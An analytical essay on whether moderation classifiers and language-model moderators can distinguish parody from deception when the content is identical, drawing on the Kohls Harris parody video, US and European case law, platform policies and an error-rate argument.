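# Can content classifiers tell parody from deception when the content is identical?

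## Parody exceptions and the systems that apply them

Content moderation means deciding what people may post on an online platform or what an AI system may make for them. Platforms and AI companies commonly forbid deceptive material, but many make exceptions for parody and satire that would otherwise break a rule. These exceptions may depend on the content's purpose, its label, its setting or the person behind it. Companies leave many of these decisions to software, and they are hard for software to make when a parody and a deception consist of exactly the same text, image or video.

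A video from the 2024 US presidential campaign comes close to that case. On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, then vice president and a candidate for president. In the video, the fake Harris thanks Joe Biden for exposing "his senility at the debate" and claims to be "the ultimate diversity hire". Lawyers for Kohls and two other plaintiffs, Chavez-Ochoa, Widmalm-Delphonse and colleagues (2025), write in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment Against AB 2839* that Kohls combined an AI imitation of Harris's voice with real clips of her at rallies, news conferences and other events. AB 2839 is a California law on deceptive election media. Kohls sued over it on the day the governor signed it, and the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) traces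 the litigation up to March 2026.

Kohls titled the video "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY", according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024). He posted it to his roughly 80,000 followers on X and 360,000 subscribers on YouTube. Elon Musk, the owner of X, shared it the same day. His whole caption was "This is amazing" with a laughing emoji, as ABC News' *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice* reports. Musk shared the video without the word "parody", according to WRTV, a local television station. He did not repost Kohls's post directly, which would have kept the original text attached.

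The court, citing Kohls's complaint, said Musk's post had over 100 million views. ABC News gives X's own figure of 130 million. One person can view a post several times, so these figures may exceed the number of people who saw it, but Musk's audience was still far larger than Kohls's 80,000 followers.

### What the two posts share

An artifact is the text, image, audio or video itself, without its caption, poster, audience or history. Context is everything outside the artifact that bears on the decision, including the caption, account, audience, stated purpose and earlier posts. Kohls and Musk posted the same artifact, a video file, in different contexts. Kohls's title was a parody label, a notice that content is parody or satire. An AI-origin label is a notice or hidden mark that indicates that AI made or altered the content, but not why. Musk's post had neither kind of label.

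Parody imitates a person, work or genre in order to mock or comment, and the parodist means people to recognise it as imitation. *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, quotes the US Supreme Court's similar definition of parody as imitation of an author's or a work's characteristic style "for comic effect or ridicule". The district court reasoned that because parody works by imitating, much digital parody will look authentic in some respect, so a ban on media that falsely look authentic will cover it.

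Satire is broader than parody. It uses ridicule as criticism, often through false news or invented quotations, and need not imitate anyone in particular. The Babylon Bee, a satirical site with the tagline "Fake news you can trust", is a co-plaintiff in Kohls's case. Its lawyers concede that many readers have mistaken its articles for news. Donald Trump once retweeted its story that Twitter had shut down its network to slow the spread of bad news about Biden. USA Today consulted fifteen sources before concluding that a Bee article about a court overturning the death of Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg was satire.

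Deception is presenting something false so that people will believe it. If a stranger had posted Kohls's file with the caption "Harris's new ad, just released", hoping voters would believe it, that would be deception, even though the file was identical. Musk's post is harder to classify. The laughing emoji suggests a joke, and ABC News reports that Musk later clarified that the video was one, but "This is amazing" would suit a genuine clip just as well. California's lawyers argued in 2024 that a voter could have taken the video for real. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California noted that they then took no position, at oral argument on the law the episode had helped bring about, on whether that law covered the video.

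### Classifiers and language-model moderators

Two kinds of software make decisions of this sort, and an exception enters them in different ways.

To build a trained classifier, people first sort thousands of posts into categories such as allowed and forbidden. A training program then adjusts the model's numbers until its output matches their sorting as closely as possible. The model gives each new post a score, such as 0.93 for "deceptive political media", and the platform sets a threshold above which it removes a post or sends it to a human reviewer. The model never receives the written rule, so a company that wants an exception for parody has to build it into the examples. The people sorting posts must mark parodies as allowed, and the parodies must differ from the deceptions in something the model takes as input. To change the exception, the company usually has to sort and train again.

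A language-model moderator is a general or specialised language model that receives the company's written policy with each post and writes a verdict, often with reasons. The company can add a parody exception by editing the policy. This approach seems better suited to exceptions, since a sentence like "allow the content if the poster is mocking it" can directly affect the decision. But the sentence is of little use if nothing in the input indicates whether the poster is mocking anything.

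If a platform passes only the Harris video to either system, the input lacks the word "PARODY", because Kohls put it in the title. If the platform also passes the title, the language model can immediately check it against the exception. The classifier can use the title only if its training examples included titles and the examples with similar titles tended to have a different label. Much of the question is therefore about which parts of a post a company feeds into the system.

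### What triggers an exception

Rule-makers write exceptions around different facts, and the facts are not equally easy to find out.

Meta's satire exception is a clear example of one that depends on the poster's purpose, although it belongs to the rule against hateful conduct rather than a rule on deception. Under Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy, content that would otherwise break the rules may stay up if the poster satirises the offending elements, or attributes them to someone else, "in order to mock or criticise them". Meta may therefore remove a sentence from one account but allow it on another that repeats it for ridicule. For some time the exception was not public. After the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, recommended publishing it, Meta committed in *Comment related to Armenian people and the Armenian genocide* to explain publicly how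 it considers satire. The exception now appears in the policy after a group of prohibitions that Meta enforces only with "additional information and/or context". Meta's *Policies* as a whole make the same division between outright bans and context-dependent ones.

YouTube's exception depends on the context viewers see with the material. It covers educational, documentary, scientific and artistic (EDSA) content, and YouTube lists satire among the kinds of context that can qualify. A reviewer first looks for a violation, then checks what context is present and where it appears. Words or narration inside the video count, as do the title and description. Comments, tags and the channel description may not count, because viewers do not always see them. For the riskiest subjects, such as hate speech and graphic violence, YouTube requires the context in the video or audio itself, where it remains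 even if another site embeds the video. In one of its examples, which is close to the parody problem, staged footage of fatal injuries is more likely to be allowed if it includes production credits, when an average viewer could not otherwise tell the performance from real violence.

Under this guidance, Kohls's title would count as context, but YouTube decides case by case and doesn't guarantee an exception. It may also age-restrict a video that qualifies for the exception. Naidu (2025), in *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions*, dates the expanded wording to December 2025 and lists the misinformation policies among those YouTube updated.

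X has the plainest rule that depends on a label. Under X's *Authenticity* (2025) policy, an account may depict another person or organisation as parody if it meets four requirements: it bears X's label for parody, commentary and fan accounts; its profile picture is not identical to the original's; and a term such as "parody" or "fake" appears both at the beginning of the account name and in the profile description. Software can check nearly all of this without any view about humour. But the rule covers accounts that pose as someone else, and Mr Reagan does not pose as Harris. For a video like Kohls's the relevant part of the policy is the one on manipulated media, which X forbids when a user shares it "as authentic" and it could cause widespread confusion or serious harm. Sharing the same media "in non-deceptive ways" is fine. That puts the weight back on the manner of sharing. (The policy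 dates from April 2025, so it is no guide to what X's rules required of Musk in 2024.)

Other rules depend on the speaker. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit using someone's likeness, including a photorealistic image or voice, without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Under this rule alone, Harris could commission an imitation of her own voice but Kohls could not do so without her consent, even if the recordings were identical. Similarly, OpenAI's rules for its web-browsing agent, *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies*, bar impersonation "without consent or legal right". YouTube, by contrast, promises in *A look at how we treat educational, documentary, scientific, and artistic content* to enforce its rules "regardless of the speaker", whether that is a celebrity, a news outlet or a public official.

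OpenAI's 2026 policy has no exception for parody or satire. The company's earlier *Usage policies* (2023) had something similar, allowing a product to simulate a real person either with that person's consent or under a clear label, "simulated" or "parody". Today a parodist has to argue that the output would not confuse anyone about what is authentic. That test may be reasonable, but it requires predicting whether viewers will be confused, whereas a reviewer could check for the old label.

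Companies also differ in how they handle underdetermined cases, in which missing context could change the right decision. Meta, writing about people who repeat slurs to condemn or reclaim them, warns, "Where intention is unclear, we may remove content." X says it may take no action on manipulated media when it cannot reliably determine whether the media are misleading. Meta's default makes a wrongful block more likely (removing or refusing parody as deception or, here, criticism as abuse), while X's makes a missed deception more likely (letting deception through as parody). The two rules concern different harms, so the companies do not necessarily disagree about parody, but the same doubtful post could come down under one approach and stay up under the other.

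### Generation, first posting and reposting

A decision about an artifact can happen when an AI system generates it, when someone first posts it, or when someone else passes it on. The decider has different context each time.

| Moment | Who decides | Usually available | Usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | The AI company | The request, the conversation, any purpose the user states | The finished post, its title, its audience |
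| First posting | The platform | The artifact, title, description, account and its earlier posts | The request that produced the artifact, later captions |
| Reposting | The platform | The artifact, the new caption, the new account | The first title and label, unless the repost keeps them attached |

A system that generates content may have to judge a request before the work is complete. Kohls's advertisement joined a cloned voice to real footage, so a company that supplied only the voice would have had just the script and a voice to imitate. A user can add "this is for a parody", but so can someone planning a deception. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbid all users, not just official campaigns, from making "deceptive synthetic media" or producing campaign messages at scale. It is not obvious whether one mock advertisement counts as campaigning at scale, and whether it is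 deceptive depends heavily on its title, which has not been written when the voice is generated.

AI companies test their systems at this stage. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* describes automated classifiers that check for signs of violations, and a test of Claude models on 600 prompts, half harmful and half legitimate. It gives election misinformation as an example of a harmful request, and campaign content and civic engagement as examples of legitimate ones. Those requests differ in what the user wants made, whereas a single request for a fake Harris advertisement might result in either parody or deception.

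Parody is easiest to judge when it is first posted. X and YouTube had Kohls's title, the Mr Reagan account and any earlier posts by Kohls, all pointing towards political comedy. However, someone who wanted to deceive could also put "parody" in the title as cover.

A direct repost keeps the original post's title, but sharing the video under a new caption, as Musk did, drops it. In *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025), the California Attorney General uses this to argue for labels inside the video, which would have appeared in Musk's post too. That is a litigant's argument, but its account of how context gets lost matches YouTube's reason for wanting context in the video or audio. A platform might also recover the title by matching Musk's copy to Kohls's earlier upload, which would show what Kohls meant by the video, but the platform would still have to work out what Musk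 meant. Musk had not clarified that the video was a joke before the weekend began, so a moderator reviewing the post on the Friday it appeared would have had only a caption of three words and an emoji to go on.

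## Three tests of parody: the author's intent, the reasonable viewer and the effect

A company has to decide which posts are parody before it can count a classifier's errors. There are at least three ways to decide, and they can lead to different answers for the same post.

The intent test depends on what the poster intended at the time of posting. A post is parody if the poster meant the audience to recognise it as imitation or ridicule, and deception if the poster knew it was false and meant the audience to believe it.

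Under the reasonable-viewer test, a post is parody if a sensible member of its audience, seeing all of it in context, would not take it as a statement of fact. This viewer is hypothetical, so a post can still be parody even if some real viewers believed it.

Under the effect test, a post is deceptive if it led people to believe something false. A survey could measure that, but only after people have seen the post, and someone would still have to decide how many people must be misled for the post to count as deceptive.

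The choice of test affects the training data. A company will get different answers if it asks the people labeling its examples "Did this person mean to fool anyone?" than if it asks "Would a sensible viewer believe this?" or "Do you believe this?" A model trained on answers to one question will look inaccurate when the company scores it against answers to another.

### The reasonable reader in court

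American courts mostly ask how a reasonable reader would understand the parody. Their rulings limit what courts and governments may punish, and a private platform can be stricter, but the rulings are still useful because judges have had to work out the details of the test.

In November 1983 Hustler magazine printed a mock Campari advertisement in which the minister Jerry Falwell describes his "first time" as a drunken encounter with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom read "ad parody -- not to be taken seriously". A jury found that nobody could reasonably read the ad as describing actual facts about Falwell, but awarded him damages for emotional distress. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that to win such damages, a public figure must show that the publication contained a false statement of fact and that the publisher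 knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

The Court therefore treated the intent to hurt differently from the knowledge that a claim is false. Hustler kept its protection even though it wanted to hurt Falwell, because the Court thought that debate would suffer if speakers had to fear a trial over whether they spoke out of hatred. A publisher can lose its protection for a claim it knows is false, but only if a reasonable reader would take the claim as fact.

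In May 2011, Esquire's politics blog reported that the publisher Joseph Farah was recalling and pulping a book, released the day before, that called Barack Obama ineligible to be president. Esquire had made the story up, and about ninety minutes after posting it added a note saying it was satire. According to Farah's complaint, customers asked for refunds and bookshops pulled the book. In *Farah v. Esquire Magazine* (2013), the D.C. Circuit ruled for Esquire even though the story had fooled some people. The judges wrote that the test is whether the story could mislead a hypothetical reasonable reader "after time for reflection". They pointed out that publishers in England and America had once reprinted as real news a speech that Benjamin Franklin had made up.

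The D.C. Circuit's reasonable reader was a regular reader of that blog, who knew that Esquire also ran pieces like "Sex Tips from Donald Rumsfeld" and had followed the dispute over Obama's birth certificate. Farah's website had published more than 40 of his articles promoting the book since Obama released the certificate, so a sudden change of heart was absurd. The article itself also contained clues, such as a nonexistent book about a moon-landing cover-up and an anonymous source who swears a lot. But the judges put the story's absurdity first, and the story is absurd only to someone who knows what Farah thinks. Esquire's lawyers had supplied an archive of articles from Farah's site and samples of the magazine's earlier satire. A language model may have learned such things about a famous person in training, but it is much less likely to know them about a local official.

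Anthony Novak made a Facebook page that looked like the Parma, Ohio, police department's and advertised, among other things, free abortions in a police van. Nearly a dozen people called the station about it, and a few of them asked if the page was real. The police arrested Novak, who spent four days in jail before making bond. A jury acquitted him, and he sued. In *Anthony Novak v. City of Parma* (2019), the Sixth Circuit wrote that the test is how a reasonable reader would see the page, not the "most gullible person on Facebook", so a few confused callers could not settle whether it was parody. The court added that a parody need not declare itself one. It left open whether Novak's page met the standard, because that was a question of fact.

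They still hadn't answered it three years later, in the Sixth Circuit's *Novak v. City of Parma* (2022). By then the judges were looking closely at what Novak had done besides write the jokes. He had deleted comments saying the page was fake, and when the department posted a warning about the page, he copied the warning onto it word for word. Novak said this deepened the satire, while the officers saw it as conduct that free-speech law did not protect. The judges thought either view was reasonable, which was enough to shield the officers from liability. The two copies of the warning are a real example of a matched pair, in which the artifact is the same but the context differs. The department posted the warning as a sincere notice to the public, while Novak posted it either as a joke or to pass for the police.

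When Novak asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, the satirical newspaper The Onion filed a brief in his support. The Onion argued that parody works by imitating its target so closely that readers briefly take it as real before they realize it is a joke, and that a disclaimer at the start ruins the effect. The Court declined to take the case. The Onion had a stake in the outcome, but I see no reason to doubt its account of how the joke works.

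 The account fits readers who stay long enough to catch on, though, better than those who scroll past a headline.

The European Court of Human Rights also trusts readers to recognize satire, but gives more weight to purpose. In *Nikowitz v. Austria*, it rejected the Austrian courts' concern that an unfocused reader might miss the irony in a satirical article about an injured athlete. In *Yevstifeyev v. Russia*, it protected a video partly because its makers clearly meant to mock an anti-gay campaign film. The court treats political satire as part of democratic debate and expects politicians to tolerate more of it than other people. But calling something a joke isn't always enough. In *Z.B. v. France*, the court accepted the conviction of a man who said he was joking when he dressed his three-year-old nephew in a T-shirt with terrorist slogans.

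### How many people believe satire

A judge can discount a dozen confused callers, but surveys suggest that satire sometimes confuses many more people. In Nieman Lab's *Maybe you know that article is satire* (2019), the communication researchers Kelly Garrett, Robert Bond and Shannon Poulsen describe a six-month study. Every two weeks, they picked ten of the most shared false political stories on social media, including satire, and asked a representative group of over 800 Americans whether claims based on those stories were true.

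The study covered 120 falsehoods, including 23 from the Babylon Bee and nine from The Onion. For eight of the Bee's claims, at least 15% of Republicans said the claim was "definitely true". The Onion's stories fooled Democrats more often than Republicans. Almost one Democrat in eight was certain that Kellyanne Conway, a White House counsellor, had questioned the value of the rule of law.

Satire may have misled fewer or more than 15% of Republicans. The respondents judged claims, and some may never have seen the articles behind them. A person who already disliked Conway might have found the claim plausible on first hearing it in the survey. But the figures also leave out everyone who believed a claim with less confidence.

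This evidence doesn't refute the reasonable-viewer test, since the test is a standard for what people should notice, and even 15% is a minority. But the survey makes it harder to say who the reasonable viewer is. Belief varied with party, so a joke that is obvious to a Democrat may not be obvious to an equally sensible Republican. The court in Farah's case could avoid this problem by imagining a regular reader of Esquire's blog. A platform can't do that so easily once a post has spread beyond its first audience. If the platform instead relies on the people who label its training examples, which jokes count as obvious may depend on those people's politics.

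An incident from 2018 shows what can happen when two organisations use different tests. The Babylon Bee published a story that CNN had bought an industrial washing machine to spin the news. Poynter (2018) reports that Snopes debunked it because some readers had taken it literally. Snopes was then one of Facebook's fact-checking partners, so Facebook began warning users who tried to share the story and told the Bee that its reach and advertising income could fall. After the Bee complained, Facebook removed the flag and called it a mistake, saying that satire differs from false news.

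Snopes's founder told Poynter that the site checks whatever people ask about, and that it could not decide what counts as "real" satire by presuming the creator's intent. That seems a fair policy for a fact-checker, because a correction helps confused readers whatever the author meant. The policy became a problem when Facebook used a finding that some readers were confused to penalise a publisher that had not tried to deceive them. Intent is a better guide to penalties than readers' confusion, although it is easy to fake. Poynter also describes a network of sites that published invented stories for advertising money, each with a satire notice in its footer.

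### The Harris video under each test

Whether Kohls's mock Harris advertisement and Musk's repost of it without the title count as parody depends on the test. Two hypothetical reposts of the same file show further differences between the tests. In the first, a user believes the video is real and shares it as Harris's new advertisement. In the second, a user knows it is fake and tries to pass it off as real, but nobody believes it.

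| Post | Intent | Reasonable viewer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohls's original | Parody | Parody | Depends on how many people believed it |
| Musk's repost | Parody, if his later clarification was sincere | Probably parody | Depends on how many people believed it |
| Sincere believer | Neither parody nor deception | Arguable | Deceptive if viewers believe it |
| Failed deceiver | Deception | Probably not a statement of fact | Not deceptive |

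Kohls's own post is easily parody under the first two tests because of its title. Musk's post is less clear, but the reasoning in Farah's case favours treating it as parody too. A candidate would hardly call herself "the ultimate diversity hire" in her own advertisement, and a reasonable viewer who thought about it for a moment would notice. The best argument against this is that the cloned voice and real footage make the video seem genuine, and many people watch such clips without stopping to think.

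The effect test separates the two posts by scale. If, hypothetically, 1% of Kohls's 80,000 followers on X believed the video, that would be 800 people. At the same rate, believers would account for 1.3 million of the 130 million views X counted for Musk's post, and the rate would probably be higher where the title was missing. A company using the effect test would also have to decide whether it cares about the share of viewers who believe the video or the number who do.

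A classifier that sorts videos only into parody and deception has no category for a user who sincerely believes the video and wants others to believe it too, because that user is neither joking nor lying. The EU's code of conduct on disinformation calls false information spread in good faith misinformation, and covers it along with disinformation, which requires an intent to deceive. The definition of disinformation excludes satire and parody, so the same video could be exempt when Kohls posts it and covered when a believer shares it.

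A platform might reasonably use more than one test when a user tries to deceive people and fails. Removing a post that nobody believes does little for viewers, but the user may try again with a better fake, so the platform has a reason to act against that user.

### A language model that scores parody

European copyright law has its own definition of parody, which researchers have recently turned into instructions for a language model. The definition comes from a dispute over a Belgian calendar. The European Audiovisual Observatory explains that a member of Vlaams Belang, a Flemish nationalist party, had parodied the cover of a well-known comic book, allegedly with a message that discriminated against foreigners.

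In *Deckmyn and Vrijheidsfonds v Vandersteen* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a parody must evoke an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and must be an expression of humour or mockery. Managing IP's *What makes a parody?* adds that a parody needs no originality beyond those differences. National courts must still balance the copyright owner's rights against freedom of expression, and decide whether the message is discriminatory.

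These criteria were written to judge copying, and a work can meet them and still deceive. A fake campaign advertisement might evoke a real one, differ noticeably from it side by side, and mock the candidate, but voters who have never seen the original might still take it for genuine.

The CJEU has since moved further from intent, at least for pastiche, which the copyright directive covers in the same clause as parody. In *Pelham II* (April 2026), it defined pastiche as a creation that evokes existing works, is recognisably different from them and engages in a creative dialogue with them. The creator need not prove a subjective intention, according to the European IP Helpdesk (2026). It is enough that someone familiar with the earlier work would recognise the pastiche. That person is more like the well-informed reader in Farah's case than a stranger scrolling through a feed.

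Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, built an evaluator on the Deckmyn criteria as part of a larger system for assessing copyright infringement. It gives a language model two texts, the source and the possible parody, and has the model rate five things:

1. how clearly the new text evokes the source;
2. how much it differs in substance, for example in its characters, plot or message;
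3. how humorous it is;
4. how strongly it mocks or criticises the source, its author, a genre or society;
5. whether the copying is proportionate to the parody, and whether the text discriminates against a protected group.

The model picks one of five verbal labels for each of the five criteria. A final prompt then gives the model all five results and their weights, and the model chooses an overall verdict from "no parody" to "strong parody", which the software converts into a score of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. Evocation and difference carry the most weight, followed by humour and mockery, then fair balance. Scharrenberg and Sun chose the weights by judgement, guided by legal doctrine.

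Weights are an awkward way to express legal conditions. Suppose they were 30% each for evocation and difference, 15% each for humour and mockery, and 10% for fair balance. A sequel with no humour or mockery could then score 70%, although it would not be a parody under Deckmyn. The model's final verdict might still be correct, but the weights don't rule out this error. Scoring humour and mockery separately has a similar drawback, since the court required only one of them.

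To check the evaluator, the researchers wrote five test cases, one for each level of the scale, and ran each five times. They did the same for the system's nine other evaluators. For every evaluator, at least 92% of scores fell within 0.1 of the intended score. This is good evidence that the model, GPT-5-nano, can follow the instructions on clear examples written for the purpose, but weaker evidence about real parodies, which are messier. Scharrenberg and Sun say that legal experts still need to check how the system's scores relate to infringement. Their main experiment, on old Dutch literature, included little parody to test the evaluator on.

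They also included a criterion only if a person or model could judge it from short excerpts without outside information. Evocation and difference are the easiest to judge this way, because the system supplies the source text. A moderator who receives only a post would first have to find out what it imitates. Humour and mockery are sometimes plain from the wording, but Esquire's article was funny mainly to people who knew Farah's views. Fair balance depends most on outside facts. A model can recognise a slur in a text, but knowing that a nationalist politician put an ambiguous cartoon on a calendar may help in judging whether the cartoon attacks foreigners.

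## Why identical content cannot be sorted by inspecting it alone

Scharrenberg and Sun's evaluator at least has two texts to compare. A moderation system often has only the artifact, and when people post the same file both as parody and to deceive, nothing in the file distinguishes one posting from the other. The argument that such a system must make mistakes has two premises:

1. A classifier that sees only the artifact gives identical artifacts the same score.
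2. Some identical artifacts call for different decisions.

If the same content is parody in some posts and deception in others, a classifier that uses only the content must get some of those decisions wrong. This holds however the classifier computes its score, so a more capable model would have the same problem.

The second premise also applies beyond parody. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) gives the example of an AI-generated picture of a protest, which may be harmless with an accurate caption but harmful with an invented one that places it at a different event. According to the paper, platforms' systems mostly judge images in isolation.

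### The lowest possible error rate

Suppose people post the same clip 1,000 times, 900 times as parody and 100 times to deceive. A content-only classifier gives every copy the same score, so a platform with a fixed threshold must either allow them all or block them all. Blocking them all would wrongly remove 900 parodies. Allowing them all produces fewer mistakes but still misses the 100 deceptive posts, a tenth of the total.

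For any clip, let p be the share of postings that are deceptive. Allowing every copy gives an error rate of p, and blocking every copy gives 1 − p. The lowest possible error rate is the smaller of the two. It is zero if everyone posts the clip for the same purpose, and it peaks at 50% when parody and deception are equally common.

Choosing at random which copies to block doesn't reduce errors. If the system blocks each copy with probability q, it wrongly blocks a share q(1 − p) of all postings and misses a share (1 − q)p, for a total error rate of p + q(1 − 2p). This total is lowest when the system allows every copy if p is below one half, or blocks every copy if p is above one half. In the example, a tenth of the copies are deceptive. Blocking a random tenth would, on average, block 90 parodies and 10 deceptions and miss the other 90 deceptions. That makes 180 mistakes, compared with 100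 if the system allowed every copy.

The Bayes error is the lowest achievable error rate. For a stream of different items, it is the average of min(η(x), 1 − η(x)), where η(x) is the probability that item x is deception rather than parody. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama credit this formula to a 1968 paper by Cover in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025). In a later paper, *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026), they write that when the class is uncertain given the input, "even a perfect predictor cannot avoid misclassification".

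A perfect predictor would give the example clip a score of 0.1 every time. That score is well calibrated, meaning it matches how often such postings turn out to be deceptive. But the platform can't use it to identify which 100 postings to remove. Ushio and colleagues point out that even a model that gives every item the same score can be well calibrated.

### When blocking everything is cheaper

A simple count of mistakes treats a wrongful block and a missed deception as equally bad. Allowing all 1,000 copies results in 100 missed deceptions, while blocking them all results in 900 wrongful blocks, so blocking is better only if a missed deception is more than nine times as bad as a wrongful block.

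*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) explains that the best decision is the one with the lowest expected loss, which can mean acting on the less likely possibility. Elkan's example is a bank refusing a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. A platform worried about a fake on the eve of an election might reasonably think that one missed deception is worse than nine wrongful blocks. It would then remove 900 parodies to stop 100 deceptions, and a better content-only model wouldn't reduce the number of parodies removed.

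In Elkan's bank example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of that payment, so the cost varies by case. For a platform, the nearest equivalent to the payment amount is probably audience size. A deceptive clip does more damage when Musk's audience sees it than when Kohls's does. But audience size is also context, so a content-only system has to assume the same average harm for every copy.

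The way a company measures performance can hide this problem. Allowing every copy of the example clip is 90% accurate but catches no deception. Ushio and colleagues (2026) warn that when one class is rare, a classifier that always picks the common one can have an error rate close to zero without learning anything. They consider two performance measures that avoid this.

The balanced error rate is the average of the share of parodies that the system wrongly blocks and the share of deceptions that it misses. For the example clip, it is 50% whether the platform allows everything, blocks everything or blocks at random. The other measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen deception scores higher than a randomly chosen parody, with ties counting as half. Copies of one clip always tie, so the AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

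Testers can use these figures to check a supposedly content-only system. If it reliably scores above 50% on matched pairs, it is probably receiving something besides the artifact, or the artifacts aren't identical. In a 2025 paper, Ushio and colleagues suggest a similar check for benchmarks, since a score above the theoretical limit may mean that the model trained on the test data.

### Poe's law, Danto and Borges

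People noticed versions of this problem well before automated moderation existed. In August 2005, during an argument about creationism on a Christian internet forum, one user told another that without the winking face in their post, people might have thought they were serious. Another member, Nathan Poe, replied that without a winking smiley "or other blatant display of humor", nobody could parody a creationist without someone mistaking the parody for a sincere view. People now call this Poe's law and apply it to extreme views in general. Jerry Schwarz had given similar advice in 1983, when he warned users of Usenet, an early discussion network, that readers easily misunderstand sarcasm without a voice or body language, and suggested using the sideways smile.

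Poe's law is only a claim that some human readers will mistake parody for sincerity. It also covers parodies that only resemble sincere posts, whereas the argument about classifiers depends on the two being identical. Poe's remedy, a smiley, works best when everyone uses it honestly. Some people have since posted extreme views without one and then, after others objected, said they were being ironic.

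In *The Artworld*, the philosopher Arthur Danto (1964) imagines two painters who decorate opposite walls of a science library. Each paints a black horizontal line across a white background. One calls the work *Newton's First Law* and says the line is the path of an isolated particle through space. The other calls theirs *Newton's Third Law* and says the line is where two masses press against each other. The surfaces are indistinguishable, but Danto counts them as different works because the first is mostly empty space and the second contains two solid bodies.

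Danto's character Testadura, a plain-speaking philistine, looks at such a painting and protests that all he sees is paint. Danto agrees that this is all anybody can see and that Testadura has overlooked nothing. He lacks knowledge of the theory and history of art, "something the eye cannot decry". Danto uses the same idea to explain why Andy Warhol's copies of Brillo cartons are art when similar cartons in a stockroom are not.

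A content-only classifier is in the same position as Testadura, the viewer in Danto's "The Artworld" who sees only paint. Better image recognition wouldn't help it sort identical clips, because there is no difference between them to detect. Danto, though, was asking what makes something art, and anyone can study the history of New York painting, whereas the purpose of a person who posts a video may be known to nobody else.

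The Argentine writer Borges made the same point comically in his 1939 story *Pierre Menard, Author of Don Quixote*. The story is a mock scholarly tribute to Menard, an invented French author who sets out to write pages that match *Don Quixote* word for word without copying them. The narrator finds the two texts "verbally identical" but thinks Menard's is far richer. He reads the phrase calling history the mother of truth as a rhetorical flourish from Cervantes in the seventeenth century, but as an astounding claim that history creates truth when it comes from Menard, a contemporary of the philosopher William James.

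Borges is making fun of critics here, and readers don't have to share the narrator's devotion to Menard. In a smaller joke that is closer to the problem of moderation, Menard publishes an attack on the poet Paul Valéry that is the exact reverse of his real opinion. Valéry understands this, presumably because he knows Menard, and they remain friends. A stranger reading the same words might take the attack as sincere.

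### Whether the copies are really identical

The first premise is true almost by definition, but only for copies that reach the classifier as the same input. Real copies often differ a little because platforms compress videos and users crop them or record them from a screen, so a classifier may score them differently. However, these differences mostly show how a file was copied and shared, and only rarely why someone posted it. Heavy compression might suggest that a clip is a repost, but both fans and deceivers repost clips.

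Platforms also have tools designed to ignore such differences. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* lists perceptual hash matching among the standard methods. The software computes a fingerprint that changes little when someone resizes or compresses an image, then compares it with a database of known harmful content. If a moderator added frames from a deceptive repost of the Harris video to such a database, Kohls's original could also match them.

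A capable model might recognise a famous clip. A language model trained on news reports about the Harris video could use that outside information to identify it as a parody by Kohls. But the same information applies to every copy, so it would not explain why a stranger was reposting the file.

A label inside the frame creates a different artifact because it changes the pixels the classifier receives, so the classifier can treat the marked and unmarked versions differently. Danto gives the example of a brilliantly forged dollar bill with "Not Legal Tender" printed across it, which he says can no longer deceive anyone. A video labeled in small print can still deceive people who scroll past the label.

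The labeled version then has its own p, which is probably lower because a visible label makes a clip less useful to a deceiver. Some deceivers may still keep the label as cover, and others may crop it out. The cropped copies look the same as any the parodist released without a label, so inspection cannot tell them apart.

### Whether the right decisions really differ

The second premise depends on the rule. If a platform bans every imitation of a candidate's voice, whatever its purpose, all 1,000 copies of a clip with a cloned voice break the rule, and a classifier can be right about every one. But the platform has then given up its exception for parody, so it still removes the 900 parodies and no longer counts those removals as mistakes.

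Judging posts by their effect, rather than by the poster's private purpose, removes the problem for one kind of rule. A company could judge a clip by how many typical viewers would believe it if they saw it without a caption. The answer is the same for every copy, so a content-only classifier could in principle get it right. But this rule would treat Kohls's titled video and Musk's repost alike, even though the title probably kept some viewers from being fooled.

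If the company judges each posting by its actual effect, identical clips can again need different decisions. Suppose it blocks any posting that misleads more than 5% of viewers, and a clip misleads 2% with its title and 10% without. A classifier without access to the title can't determine whether a posting exceeds the limit. The reasonable-viewer test has the same problem, because that viewer sees the whole post in context.

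The formula also assumes that each posting has a right answer, but people may disagree about that answer even when they have the context. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of moderation on Reddit, found that at least two moderators had made opposite judgements in about one in seven decisions. The study covered moderation decisions of all kinds, so the figure for parody may be higher or lower. Still, this disagreement suggests that a company's measured error rate can exceed min(p, 1 − p) for reasons other than missing information.

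### How often the limit matters

Most parody contains signs that it is parody, such as the invented moon-landing book in Esquire's story about Farah or the fake Harris's "diversity hire" line. When the signs are this strong, few people would use the artifact to deceive, so p and the lowest possible error rate are both close to zero.

The minimum error rate across a whole platform may therefore be low. If 2% of postings contained clips like the one in the example, and every other posting could be classified correctly from its content, the minimum would be 0.2%. On a million postings, that would be 2,000 missed deceptions. The errors would also be concentrated among the most convincing imitations. If The Onion is right that good parody briefly passes for the real thing, that group includes some of the best parody as well as the clips most useful to deceivers.

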